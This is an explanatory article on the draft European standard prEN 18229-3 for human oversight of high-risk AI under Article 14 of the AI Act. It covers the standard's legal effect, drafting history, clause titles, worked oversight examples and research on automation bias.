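# The European Standard on Human Oversight of High-Risk AI (prEN 18229-3)

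## What is the human oversight standard, and who is writing it?

prEN 18229-3 is a draft European standard on human oversight of artificial intelligence. It deals with how companies should build and supply AI systems so that people can monitor them, overrule them and stop them. The prefix "prEN" marks a European standard that still awaits adoption. Behind the draft stands Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, under which people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. A high-risk AI system is one in a use or product that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Article 14 sets the goal in five paragraphs and leaves the engineering open. The standard's purpose is to turn the goal into technical requirements.

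In December 2026 the text is still a draft. It went to public enquiry in the summer, the stage at which national standards bodies vote on a draft and anyone may comment on it through them. BSI published the British edition, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 30 July. The German standards institute, DIN, published its own on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN still listed the text as a draft in mid-November, and neither the result of the vote nor a publication date is public. Anyone who wants to read the draft must buy it, from €105.20 in Germany, so most public discussion of its clauses relies on the contents list and commentators' accounts.

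### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk AI system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters in particular for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality or accuracy.

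Paragraph 3 allows two kinds of measure, and the provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system before sale, where that is technically feasible. It only identifies the second kind, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, carries them out. In a CV-screening tool, for example, a display that shows the reasons for a low score and lets a recruiter restore the candidate would be a built-in measure, while a rule that a second recruiter looks at every rejection would be for the deployer to carry out. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

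Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people in charge of oversight ("designated persons" in the draft standard's vocabulary) can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what a system outputs;
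- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Automation bias is harder for a provider to address than the stop button in this list. The provider can install and test a button, but awareness of the bias depends on somebody else's employee. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

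Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because such systems have obvious uses in those fields.

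### How a standard gains legal effect

Following the standard is voluntary, but the presumption of conformity gives providers an incentive to do so. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still find that the product does not meet them, but they have to show why.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission first issues a standardisation request, a formal decision that sets what the standards must cover, and the standards bodies may accept or decline it. They then draft, hold their votes and adopt. The Commission checks the result against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only that last step brings the presumption. An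 adopted standard without a citation is good advice and nothing more. (These rules come from Regulation 1025/2012, which the Commission now wants to replace, as Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, notes.)

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires every harmonised standard for the AI Act to include an Annex Z that matches its clauses to the law and names any relevant requirement the standard leaves out. If the oversight standard left out the two-person check, a provider of face-recognition systems would have to demonstrate compliance with that requirement another way.

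Although the standard is voluntary, some companies may need it to avoid assessment by an outside body. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission writes itself. Product law also lets makers of certain regulated products skip the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all of the AI Act's system requirements. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates this condition. If a single standard is missing, such as the one on oversight, companies could therefore lose the cheaper option of self-assessment even with every other standard in place. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity, if the standards bodies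 refuse a request, run late or deliver something inadequate.

### CEN, CENELEC, JTC 21 and Working Group 4

CEN and CENELEC are private associations based in Brussels whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. CENELEC handles electrotechnical subjects and CEN handles most others. They set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, to write standards that "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg data sheet from Portail Qualité, reproduces this wording. In July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and had 35 under way.

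JTC 21 is a small committee. When it surveyed its members and observers in spring 2025, 195 people were eligible to answer, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Projects are confidential while under way. People disagree about who should get to take part, and in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

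The committee has five working groups. Working Group 4, "Foundational and societal aspects", drafts the standards on human oversight, logging and transparency, and wrote one on the competence of professional AI ethicists. Working Group 1 gives strategic advice, and Working Group 2 handles operational matters such as risk and quality management. Working Group 3 covers engineering questions, including bias and datasets, and Working Group 5 covers cybersecurity. StandICT.eu, a programme that supports standards experts, lists Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai, both of France, as "convenor" in *AI trustworthiness framework*, its page about the draft. Convenor is the usual title for the head of a working group, but the page does not specify which group each of them leads.

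ISO/IEC 42105, an international text on human oversight, offers only guidance, while the European draft also sets requirements. JTC 21 could not simply have adopted the international text anyway, because the Commission's 2025 request discourages basing harmonised standards on international ones unless these fit the purpose and approach of the AI Act, including its aim of protecting fundamental rights.

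### What the Commission asked for

The Commission circulated a draft request in December 2022, adopted a request in May 2023 as C(2023)3215, and replaced it on 23 June 2025 with C(2025) 3871. The 2022 draft and the 2025 request look quite different on human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) called for standards specifying human oversight "measures and procedures", both those that providers build into the system and those that users carry out. These had to enable users to understand, monitor, interpret and assess the system's operation, and to intervene in it. Remote biometric identification required a check by two people. "Where justified", the standards were also to define oversight measures specific to certain AI systems, in light of their intended purpose.

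The 2025 section, which is two sentences long, requires the standards to set specifications for human oversight that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14".

The 2025 text leaves out less than the difference in length suggests. In 2022 the AI Act was still under negotiation, so the Commission had to write out what it wanted; by 2025 it could refer to the finished law. The two kinds of measure are in Article 14(3), and the two-person check is in Article 14(5). Article 14(4) also mentions automation bias, which the oversight section of the 2022 draft did not.

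The instruction to define oversight measures for particular kinds of system was removed, and Article 14 has no substitute for it. The article requires measures to suit the context of use, but it doesn't require anyone to write down what that means for credit scoring as opposed to exam monitoring.

The general part of the 2025 request still refers readers to the oversight section for "specific requirements for vertical specifications", meaning specifications particular to a sector or use, but that section no longer contains any. The same sentence appears word for word in the 2022 draft, where the reference was correct. It also refers to the section on accuracy, which has kept its system-specific clause. The reference to the oversight section was most likely left in by mistake during editing, and it would be hard to base a duty on it. Other passages of the general part allow vertical specifications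 without requiring them. They do require standards to offer at least a range of technical solutions from which a provider can choose according to its system's purpose. Where applicable, standards must also include "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance, which is a demanding requirement for a standard about human attention.

This comparison calls for some caution. The 2022 text carried a notice that the Commission had neither adopted nor endorsed it, so it is evidence of what officials had in mind. CEN and CENELEC accepted the 2023 version. In the preamble to the 2025 request, the Commission wrote that the technical content of the standards should stay as it was in 2023, so it apparently did not think it was lowering its demands.

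### From one framework to a separate Part 3

Oversight was at first part of a single "AI trustworthiness framework", a Working Group 4 project that DIN dates to 9 April 2024. The group's drafters sent a working draft to national experts on 12 November 2024 and gave them until 10 December to comment, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024). At that point the framework set out high-level requirements and directed readers to more detailed standards on matters such as data, logging and cybersecurity.

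By February 2026 it had become two documents. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ETUC reported that the group circulated a revised Part 1 in December 2025, dealt with the remaining objections in two January meetings, and then sent its final version to the Commission ahead of the enquiry.

That version never went to enquiry as one piece. On 11 March 2026 the Serbian standards institute registered a new Part 3 titled "Transparency and human oversight", as ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. By July the three parts were logging, transparency and human oversight. Logging kept the original project number and went to enquiry first, in May, as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Oversight received a new number and, in DIN's records, a start date of 29 May 2026. The draft is older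 than that date suggests, because the group had already taken a text on oversight through a full round of comments under another title. The split also means that a "no" to one part need not hold up the others.

prEN 18229-3 could fail its enquiry vote, as prEN 18286, the draft on quality management systems for AI providers, did in January 2026. prEN 18286 fell short both on the number of national members in favour and on the count weighted by population, and it drew 1,288 comments. The committee worked through them and tried again, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. The Official Journal reference followed on 14 October, as Digital Policy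 Alert also recorded. The failed vote delayed the standard by some months. If prEN 18229-3 passes its enquiry, the process could be quicker, because an October 2025 decision lets CEN and CENELEC skip the second, formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next edition, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains.

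### When the duties apply

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original dates. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

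The European Union left Articles 14, 26 and 41 unchanged. Article 40, on harmonised standards, gained one paragraph, which requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. Other changes narrow the scope of Article 14. AI in machinery moved to the list of products to which the Act's system requirements do not directly apply. For the remaining regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit requirements because product law already protects people at least as well. The limited requirements could include human oversight.

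The delay gives the drafters a reasonable chance of finishing in time. prEN 18286 took about five and a half months from the close of its failed enquiry to be adopted, and three more to be cited in the Official Journal. At that pace, Part 3 would be adopted in March 2027 and cited in June, half a year before the first duties apply. The Commission's request is the tighter constraint. Its deadline of 31 August 2025 has passed, and the request itself expires on 28 February 2027, before the projected adoption. When drafting under the 2023 request ran late, the Commission issued a new one with later dates, and it could do so again.

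## What would the draft require of companies that supply high-risk AI?

DIN publishes the contents list of prEN 18229-3 and a short scope statement for free, and sells the rest. According to the scope, the document contains "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" on human oversight, and is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The contents list gives the title of every clause. A title such as "Reaction timeframe" shows the clause's subject but not what it requires, which could range from writing down an estimate to proving one in tests.

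Readers could see more of the draft during the enquiry. According to DGUV Forum's *Normung im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz*, an article from Germany's statutory accident insurers, anyone can read a newly published German draft free on DIN's website and has at least 60 days to comment. BSI had a similar page for reading and commenting on the draft, which showed four comments. The Greek standards body put much of a different draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), on an open web page. Nobody seems to have done the same for the oversight draft or quoted its clauses in public.

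The closest thing to an outside account is *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the German electrotechnical association VDE published in February, when one draft still covered oversight, logging and transparency. VDE expected the text to cover the link with risk management, technical measures in the system, measures for the deployer, remote biometric identification and the instructions for use. The summer's contents list includes all of these topics, so the split into separate parts apparently did not change the plan much. In the meantime, companies can find free, non-binding advice in *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

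Annex ZA, on page 28 of the draft, is the official table matching clauses to the AI Act, but the free contents list shows only the annex's heading. The matches below are therefore an interpretation based on the clause titles.

| Clause | Subject | Part of the AI Act it appears to serve |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Integration with risk management | Article 14(2), and the rule in 14(3) that measures must suit the risk |
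| 5.3 | Three categories of oversight measure | Article 14(3)(a), and monitoring under 14(4)(a) |
| 5.4 | Measures that the deployer carries out | Article 14(3)(b) |
| 5.5 | Automation bias and human factors | Article 14(4)(b) |
| 5.6 | Interpretation of outputs, training material | Article 14(4)(c) and (a) |
| 5.7.2 to 5.7.4 | Disregard, override, reverse | Article 14(4)(d) |
| 5.7.5 | Safe state transition | Article 14(4)(e) |
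| 5.8 | Remote biometric identification | Article 14(5) |
| 6 | Instructions for use, technical documentation | Articles 13 and 11 |

One element of Article 14(4), the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, has no clause title of its own. The general clause that opens 5.7 may cover it.

### Risk scenarios and reaction time

Clause 5.2 would first have providers identify risk scenarios. They would presumably take these from the risk management process that the AI Act already requires. A separate 71-page draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers that process. Its definition of harm, which CEN-CENELEC's logging draft borrows, includes interference with fundamental rights as well as injury. For a hiring tool, one scenario might be that the system marks down everyone with a career gap, which would harm mothers most.

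The free preview of the logging draft includes a few pages of requirements, which also give some idea of how Working Group 4 derives duties from scenarios. Providers must answer set questions about each hazardous situation, and the answers determine what they have to do. For example, if the harm is irreversible, they must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its cause. The oversight draft may work similarly, but its contents list shows no table except the one in Annex ZA, so any such rules would have to be in the running text.

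"Reaction timeframe" (5.2.2) may well matter most to engineers. Whatever the clause demands, the arithmetic behind it is simple. A designated person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond < time from error to harm.

Clause 5.2.4, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", evidently covers systems in which a person cannot intervene in real time. Its title is consistent with two very different duties. The clause could let the provider use automatic safeguards instead, or it could require the provider to prove first that no slower design would work.

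"Overload and conflict" (5.2.5) is just as open to interpretation. Overload presumably means more alerts or cases than a person can handle. Conflict might mean that two designated persons give the system opposite instructions, or that a person's oversight duties clash with the rest of her job. The remaining clauses cover the choice and documentation of measures (5.2.3) and the review of oversight assignments (5.2.6). It is hard to guess what a provider would do under 5.2.6, since under Article 26 the deployer assigns people.

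### Three kinds of measure

Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In retrospective review, a person examines outputs after the system has produced them, which leaves the most time for thought but may come too late. In alert-triggered intervention, the person can do other work until the system signals a problem. This is cheaper than continuous monitoring, but an error that the system fails to detect triggers no alert. In continuous monitoring, someone watches for as long as the system runs, which is expensive and tiring.

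In many offices, an output has no effect until somebody approves it. The draft has no separate category for this arrangement. It would count as retrospective review if "retrospective" means "after the output", but not if it means "after the output has taken effect".

Two invented cases, one slow and one fast, show how reaction time limits the choice of oversight method. In the slow case, a system ranks job applicants and the rejection emails go out two days later. Nobody loses an interview because of a wrong ranking until then, so a recruiter has 48 hours to catch it and retrospective review can work.

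Two days may still be too short. If the system rejects 400 people and reviewing each case properly takes three minutes, the review takes 20 hours. One recruiter has about 16 working hours in two days, or none if the ranking runs on a Friday evening. The company could assign a second recruiter. It could also have the system flag borderline scores and odd patterns, such as a sudden jump in rejections from one university, though this would miss errors that look ordinary. The safest option would be for the provider to build the tool so that no rejection is sent until a person releases it, because a lapse would then only delay an email. Continuous monitoring would add almost nothing, as the list does not change during the two days.

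In the fast case, a system controls part of an electricity grid. Harm follows an error within 2 seconds, and a person needs 10 seconds to react. Continuous monitoring cannot prevent the harm, because even a designated person who never looks away would react 8 seconds too late. An alert at the moment of the error would also come too late. It would have to come at least 8 seconds before the error, which is possible only for faults that build up slowly, such as an overheating line.

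For all other faults, something automatic has to act within the 2 seconds. The provider could put fixed limits on what the system may switch, or add a separate protective device that hands control to conventional equipment. Recital 73 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports this approach by calling, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". People would set the limits and decide beforehand whether the system may run during a storm, then review its decisions afterwards. Stopping the system after 10 seconds also helps if the same fault would otherwise recur a minute later.

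It is debatable whether a fixed limit counts as human oversight. Article 14 ties oversight measures to the system's autonomy and context of use, and the abilities it lists need only be "appropriate and proportionate". On that wording, people who set the limits and can withdraw the system oversee it, although they cannot prevent every error. A stricter reader could call the limit an ordinary safety feature and conclude that nobody is overseeing the system when it matters. Clause 5.2.4 could confirm the Article 14 reading or rule it out, and for makers of fast control systems it is probably the clause most worth paying to read.

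### What the provider may leave to the deployer

Article 14(3) lets a provider leave some measures to the deployer, so a provider may be tempted to add a sentence to the manual rather than pay for a redesign. Clause 5.4 of the draft appears to limit this. It covers the conditions for relying on deployers' measures, "Limitations on residual risk", and specifications for notifications that the deployer sets up, perhaps alerts to the phone of whoever is on duty.

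Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its own measures. Article 9 of the AI Act already requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to accept only a tolerable residual risk. Clause 5.4.2 presumably limits how much of that risk a provider may leave for the customer's staff to manage. In the hiring case, it might stop a provider from selling a tool that sends rejections instantly and relying on a note that advises customers to check them first.

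This clause also matters to deployers, even though the standard is mainly for providers. VDE notes that the law obliges deployers to use the system according to its instructions, carry out the oversight measures and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. If a provider writes "review every rejection" into the instructions, its customer therefore needs enough recruiters to do so.

### Disregard, override, reverse and safe state

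Clauses 5.5 and 5.6 concern automation bias and the interpretation of outputs, and clause 5.7 moves on to the controls themselves. It names four functions. In their ordinary meaning, and applied to the invented cases, they differ as follows:

- To disregard an output is to leave it unused. The recruiter ignores the ranking and reads the applications herself.
- To override an output is to replace it. She moves an applicant from the rejected group to the interview list, and the system continues with her decision.
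- To reverse an output is to undo it after it has taken effect. The rejection has already gone out, so she withdraws it and invites the applicant after all.
- A safe state transition affects the whole system. The company halts the ranking and holds all emails, or the grid system hands over to conventional controls.

Section 3.4 of the draft defines terms related to human oversight, and those definitions may be narrower.

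Each function has its own design requirements. A recruiter can disregard a ranking only if no automatic step follows from it. To override the ranking, the recruiter needs permission to edit it, and every later step has to use the edited version. Reversing a decision requires a record of the earlier state, and even then the company cannot offer a job that it has since given to someone else. In the grid case, a person has no time to disregard or override anything, and reversal means restoring power after it has failed. The only remaining option is the safe state, which the system or a protective device would have to reach without waiting for a person.

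"Safe state transition", the phrase in the draft's title, describes the task better than the "stop" button mentioned in Article 14. The article requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which is harder than just stopping it. Switching off a grid controller, for example, could cause a blackout. The provider has to work out in advance which state is safe, and this may depend on the load, the weather or what else has failed.

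### The two-person check in practice

As worded in Article 14(5), the two-person check for remote biometric identification governs the deployer's conduct, so a busy security desk could ignore it. The title of clause 5.8.1, "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", suggests that the provider would have to build the check into the product. For example, a casino might compare visitors' faces with a list of banned gamblers. Under a strict version of the clause, the guard at the door would see no name until both reviewers had confirmed the match.

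Clause 5.8.2 covers the review process and its interface, and clause 5.8.3 covers "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms". An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. If two reviewers each wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and they err independently, both will confirm one false match in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, the rate rises to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055, more than five times as high, though the records still show two confirmations.

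A provider can reduce copying by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second is in, and by rejecting two confirmations from the same account. It can do less about errors that both reviewers would make independently. Both see the same blurred picture, so a stranger who looks like a banned gambler to one will look like him to the other. The real error rate will therefore usually be higher than one in a hundred.

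Clause 5.8.4 adds documentation requirements. The logging draft has a corresponding clause, "Natural persons involved in review", so an authority should be able to find out afterwards who confirmed a match.

The two-person check takes time. If it takes a minute, the banned gambler will have reached the tables before the guard learns his name, but a casino can tolerate that. The delay is more serious for police looking for an armed suspect, and the exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum allows for such cases. Because the exception depends on EU or national law, a police force cannot exempt itself. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the exception removes only the requirement for separate verification by two people, and the rest of the article still applies.

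A provider that sells the same product to casinos and to an exempt police force would need a block that it can switch off for the police but not for the casinos. The block offers little protection if a casino's manager can find the setting that turns it off.

### Documentation

Clause 6 has separate parts on the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, and the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. VDE expected the instructions to set out technical and organisational measures and the competence that the deployer's designated persons need. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures, whether or not the provider follows the standard. In the grid case, the provider would naturally record the 2 seconds, the 10 seconds and the reasons for choosing automatic limits in the technical documentation.

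An auditor can check such documents fairly easily. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), standards and quality thresholds can test for adequate documentation, but traditional methods cannot easily address effective human oversight. A provider could thus have adequate documentation while the recruiter still approves whatever the system suggests.

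### The international counterpart

ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers similar ground for a wider audience. It offers guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems to organisations of all types, including hospitals and banks that use AI but don't build it. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable. It contains guidance and no requirements, so a company cannot breach it, and following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

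The international project started before the European one. DIN dates it to August 2023, and the vote on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. Germany's comment period on the ISO/IEC draft ended on 16 February 2026, more than five months before the European draft appeared. DIN's project page lists the ISO/IEC text as a draft standard. The same German committee follows both projects, which should help keep their vocabulary aligned, but only the European text has to satisfy Article 14.

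## Can a standard ensure competent overseers and limit automation bias?

The AI Act divides responsibility for the person assigned to oversee a high-risk system between the provider and the deployer. The provider must enable her to "remain aware" of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)), and the deployer must choose and support someone with the competence, training and authority for the job (Article 26(2)). The provider will probably never meet her, and the deployer may have had no say in how her screen was designed.

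prEN 18229-3 is mainly a standard for providers, so it affects the deployer's duty only indirectly. A provider could state in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow, that reviewers need two days of training, but the deployer still decides whom to train. A standard for providers also cannot give a junior recruiter the authority to overrule software that her manager likes.

### What the draft covers

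DIN's contents list shows five relevant clauses. They are "Awareness of automation bias" (5.5.1), "Testing for automation bias" (5.5.2), "Output interpretation support for designated persons" (5.6.1), "Training material for designated persons" (5.6.2) and, for remote biometric identification, "Manual reviewer competency requirements" (5.8.5).

Clauses 5.5.1, 5.5.2 and 5.6.1 all start on page 21, so the two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page. That is enough room to require a test but hardly enough to specify its sample sizes, error rates and pass mark. The competency clause shares page 26 with parts of three others, so it has space for little more than Article 14(5)'s requirement that reviewers have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

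"Testing for automation bias" could mean an experiment on whether people rely too much on this particular product, a quiz for designated persons, or software that looks for suspicious approval patterns once the system is in use. A quiz would be by far the cheapest option but also the least informative.

VDE was describing the earlier, combined draft when it expected the instructions for use to cover designated persons' competence. The current contents list does not show whether the clause on instructions still covers this. Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias, though VDE summarised it as requiring "prevention of automation bias", and much of the legal argument depends on that difference.

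### Requirements for products, not people

Before the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, it assesses the text against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. It described the checklist in its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, and had already used it in February 2025 to review all the draft AI standards. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties and not be "set to an economic operator and its competence or resources".

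"Economic operator" is the EU's term for a company in the supply chain, such as a manufacturer or importer, so this criterion affects designated persons only indirectly, because trained staff are one of a company's resources. A requirement that the provider supply a training module describes something that comes with the product, while a requirement that the deployer employ reviewers with six months' experience concerns the company's staff.

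Clause 5.8.5 seems the most likely to conflict with the checklist. But the Commission also asked for standards that cover every element of Article 14, including competent reviewers. The drafters could turn competence into a product feature, for example by having the software accept confirmations only from accounts that the deployer has registered as trained. An auditor could verify this easily, but would be checking a database entry rather than the reviewer's competence. The Commission may also be flexible. In October it cited EN 18286, which covers a provider's quality management. The AI Act explicitly requires a quality management system, so the Commission presumably relaxes the criterion where the law itself regulates the organisation.

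Clause 5.5 adds nothing to the Act if it only repeats that people must be aware of automation bias, but it arguably interprets the Act if it defines awareness as a measurable reduction in bias. A test method might avoid both problems, provided another team could repeat the test and get a similar result.

### Awareness as a legal duty

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The two legal scholars ask how anyone could enforce it. Awareness is a state of mind, and courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. But a provider could argue that it only has to *enable* awareness of the bias, so a warning on the screen would be enough, whether or not anyone took it in.

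Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider that never checks whether its warnings work cannot know whether oversight is effective. They suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence of a breach.

Automation bias is hard to prove. A recruiter who approves a wrong rejection may have trusted the ranking too much, or she may simply have misjudged the applicant. A single decision rarely shows which, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually be too expensive. Testimony from psychologists is more practical. They could examine what the company told its staff and how quickly the staff made decisions. Four hundred approvals in ten minutes, for example, would be hard to explain without automation bias.

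Someone also has to know which decisions were wrong. Suppose a provider treats a shortlist as unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75%. The designated person reviews the applications, finds the choice fair and lets it stand. She may have deferred to the machine, or she may have used her judgement as the law intends. EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell which she did.

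Many causes of automation bias are also outside the provider's control. Besides the interface and the information on it, Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, accountability for outcomes and the social environment. They therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 as requiring deployers, too, to enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. This reading is sensible, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

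A duty that covers only over-reliance can also make things worse, because a provider that fears blame for automation bias has an incentive to make people distrust its system. If recruiters then reject sound recommendations, their errors harm the deployer, and applicants may lose interviews they deserved.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep their knowledge up to date. A standard could also include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Laux and Ruschemeier consider experiments on each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expected lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require them for every high-risk system. Clause 5.5.2 may be more ambitious than they expected.

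The proposal would be hard to audit because researchers disagree about automation bias, and two auditors could in good faith reach different views of the state of research. The Commission's checklist calls for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A dated list of measures that the committee revises every few years would fit the checklist better, although it would always be somewhat out of date.

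### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to check oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to establish whether the designated person knows about the risk of trusting the system too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but it does not show that oversight works. It is also unclear where the list should end, since working hours and personal skills matter too.

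In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare several designs. Experiments give direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

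Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, with an experiment where the checklist does not give a clear enough result. This trigger seems too weak for automation bias, because a question like "Has the designated person learned about automation bias?" nearly always gets a clear yes and so would rarely lead to an experiment. It would be better to require providers to run one experiment for each main version of the interface, and deployers to complete a checklist and do occasional spot checks. Small providers would still find this expensive.

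A checklist can include questions that call for experimental evidence. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into a toolkit for recruitment software, with 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question under Article 14 is which tools help people interpret the system's output. Another, under the technical documentation, is about measures against automation bias and "what evidence shows they work". The toolkit's examples of such evidence are usability results and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a design.

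Punzi and colleagues also include questions about drills in which people have to detect anomalies and stop the system, and about how the provider reassesses oversight after changing the model, the data or the interface. These are good questions that could take a provider months to answer, but the one on automation bias has no pass mark, so an auditor would still have to decide whether a small improvement is enough.

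Bauer (2026) similarly argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI errors, that regulators can observe whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but that this is a poor indicator of her ability to overrule the system. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His evidence is an experiment with 40 clinicians.

### Do warnings, training or better design help?

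*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that experiment, in which clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read every scan once with AI and once without, with a 14-day break between rounds. The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings, a clinician who was right without AI gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one. These cases made up 45.5% of all errors with AI, the figure Bauer cites.

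That figure probably overstates the bias, because people do not always judge the same scan the same way twice. In 0.8% of readings, the clinician made the opposite switch, from wrong alone to right in the AI round, even though the AI was wrong. A fairer comparison uses the published percentages for scans that the AI got wrong, on which clinicians were right about 77% of the time alone and 67% with AI. A drop of ten points is still a serious problem, and it occurred despite warnings. Wang and colleagues had shown the clinicians examples of AI errors, displayed the AI's confidence in colour and told them not to rely on it completely. The AI still misled them most where its stated confidence was only 25%. The team later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. The warnings may have helped somewhat, since the study had no group without warnings for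 comparison.

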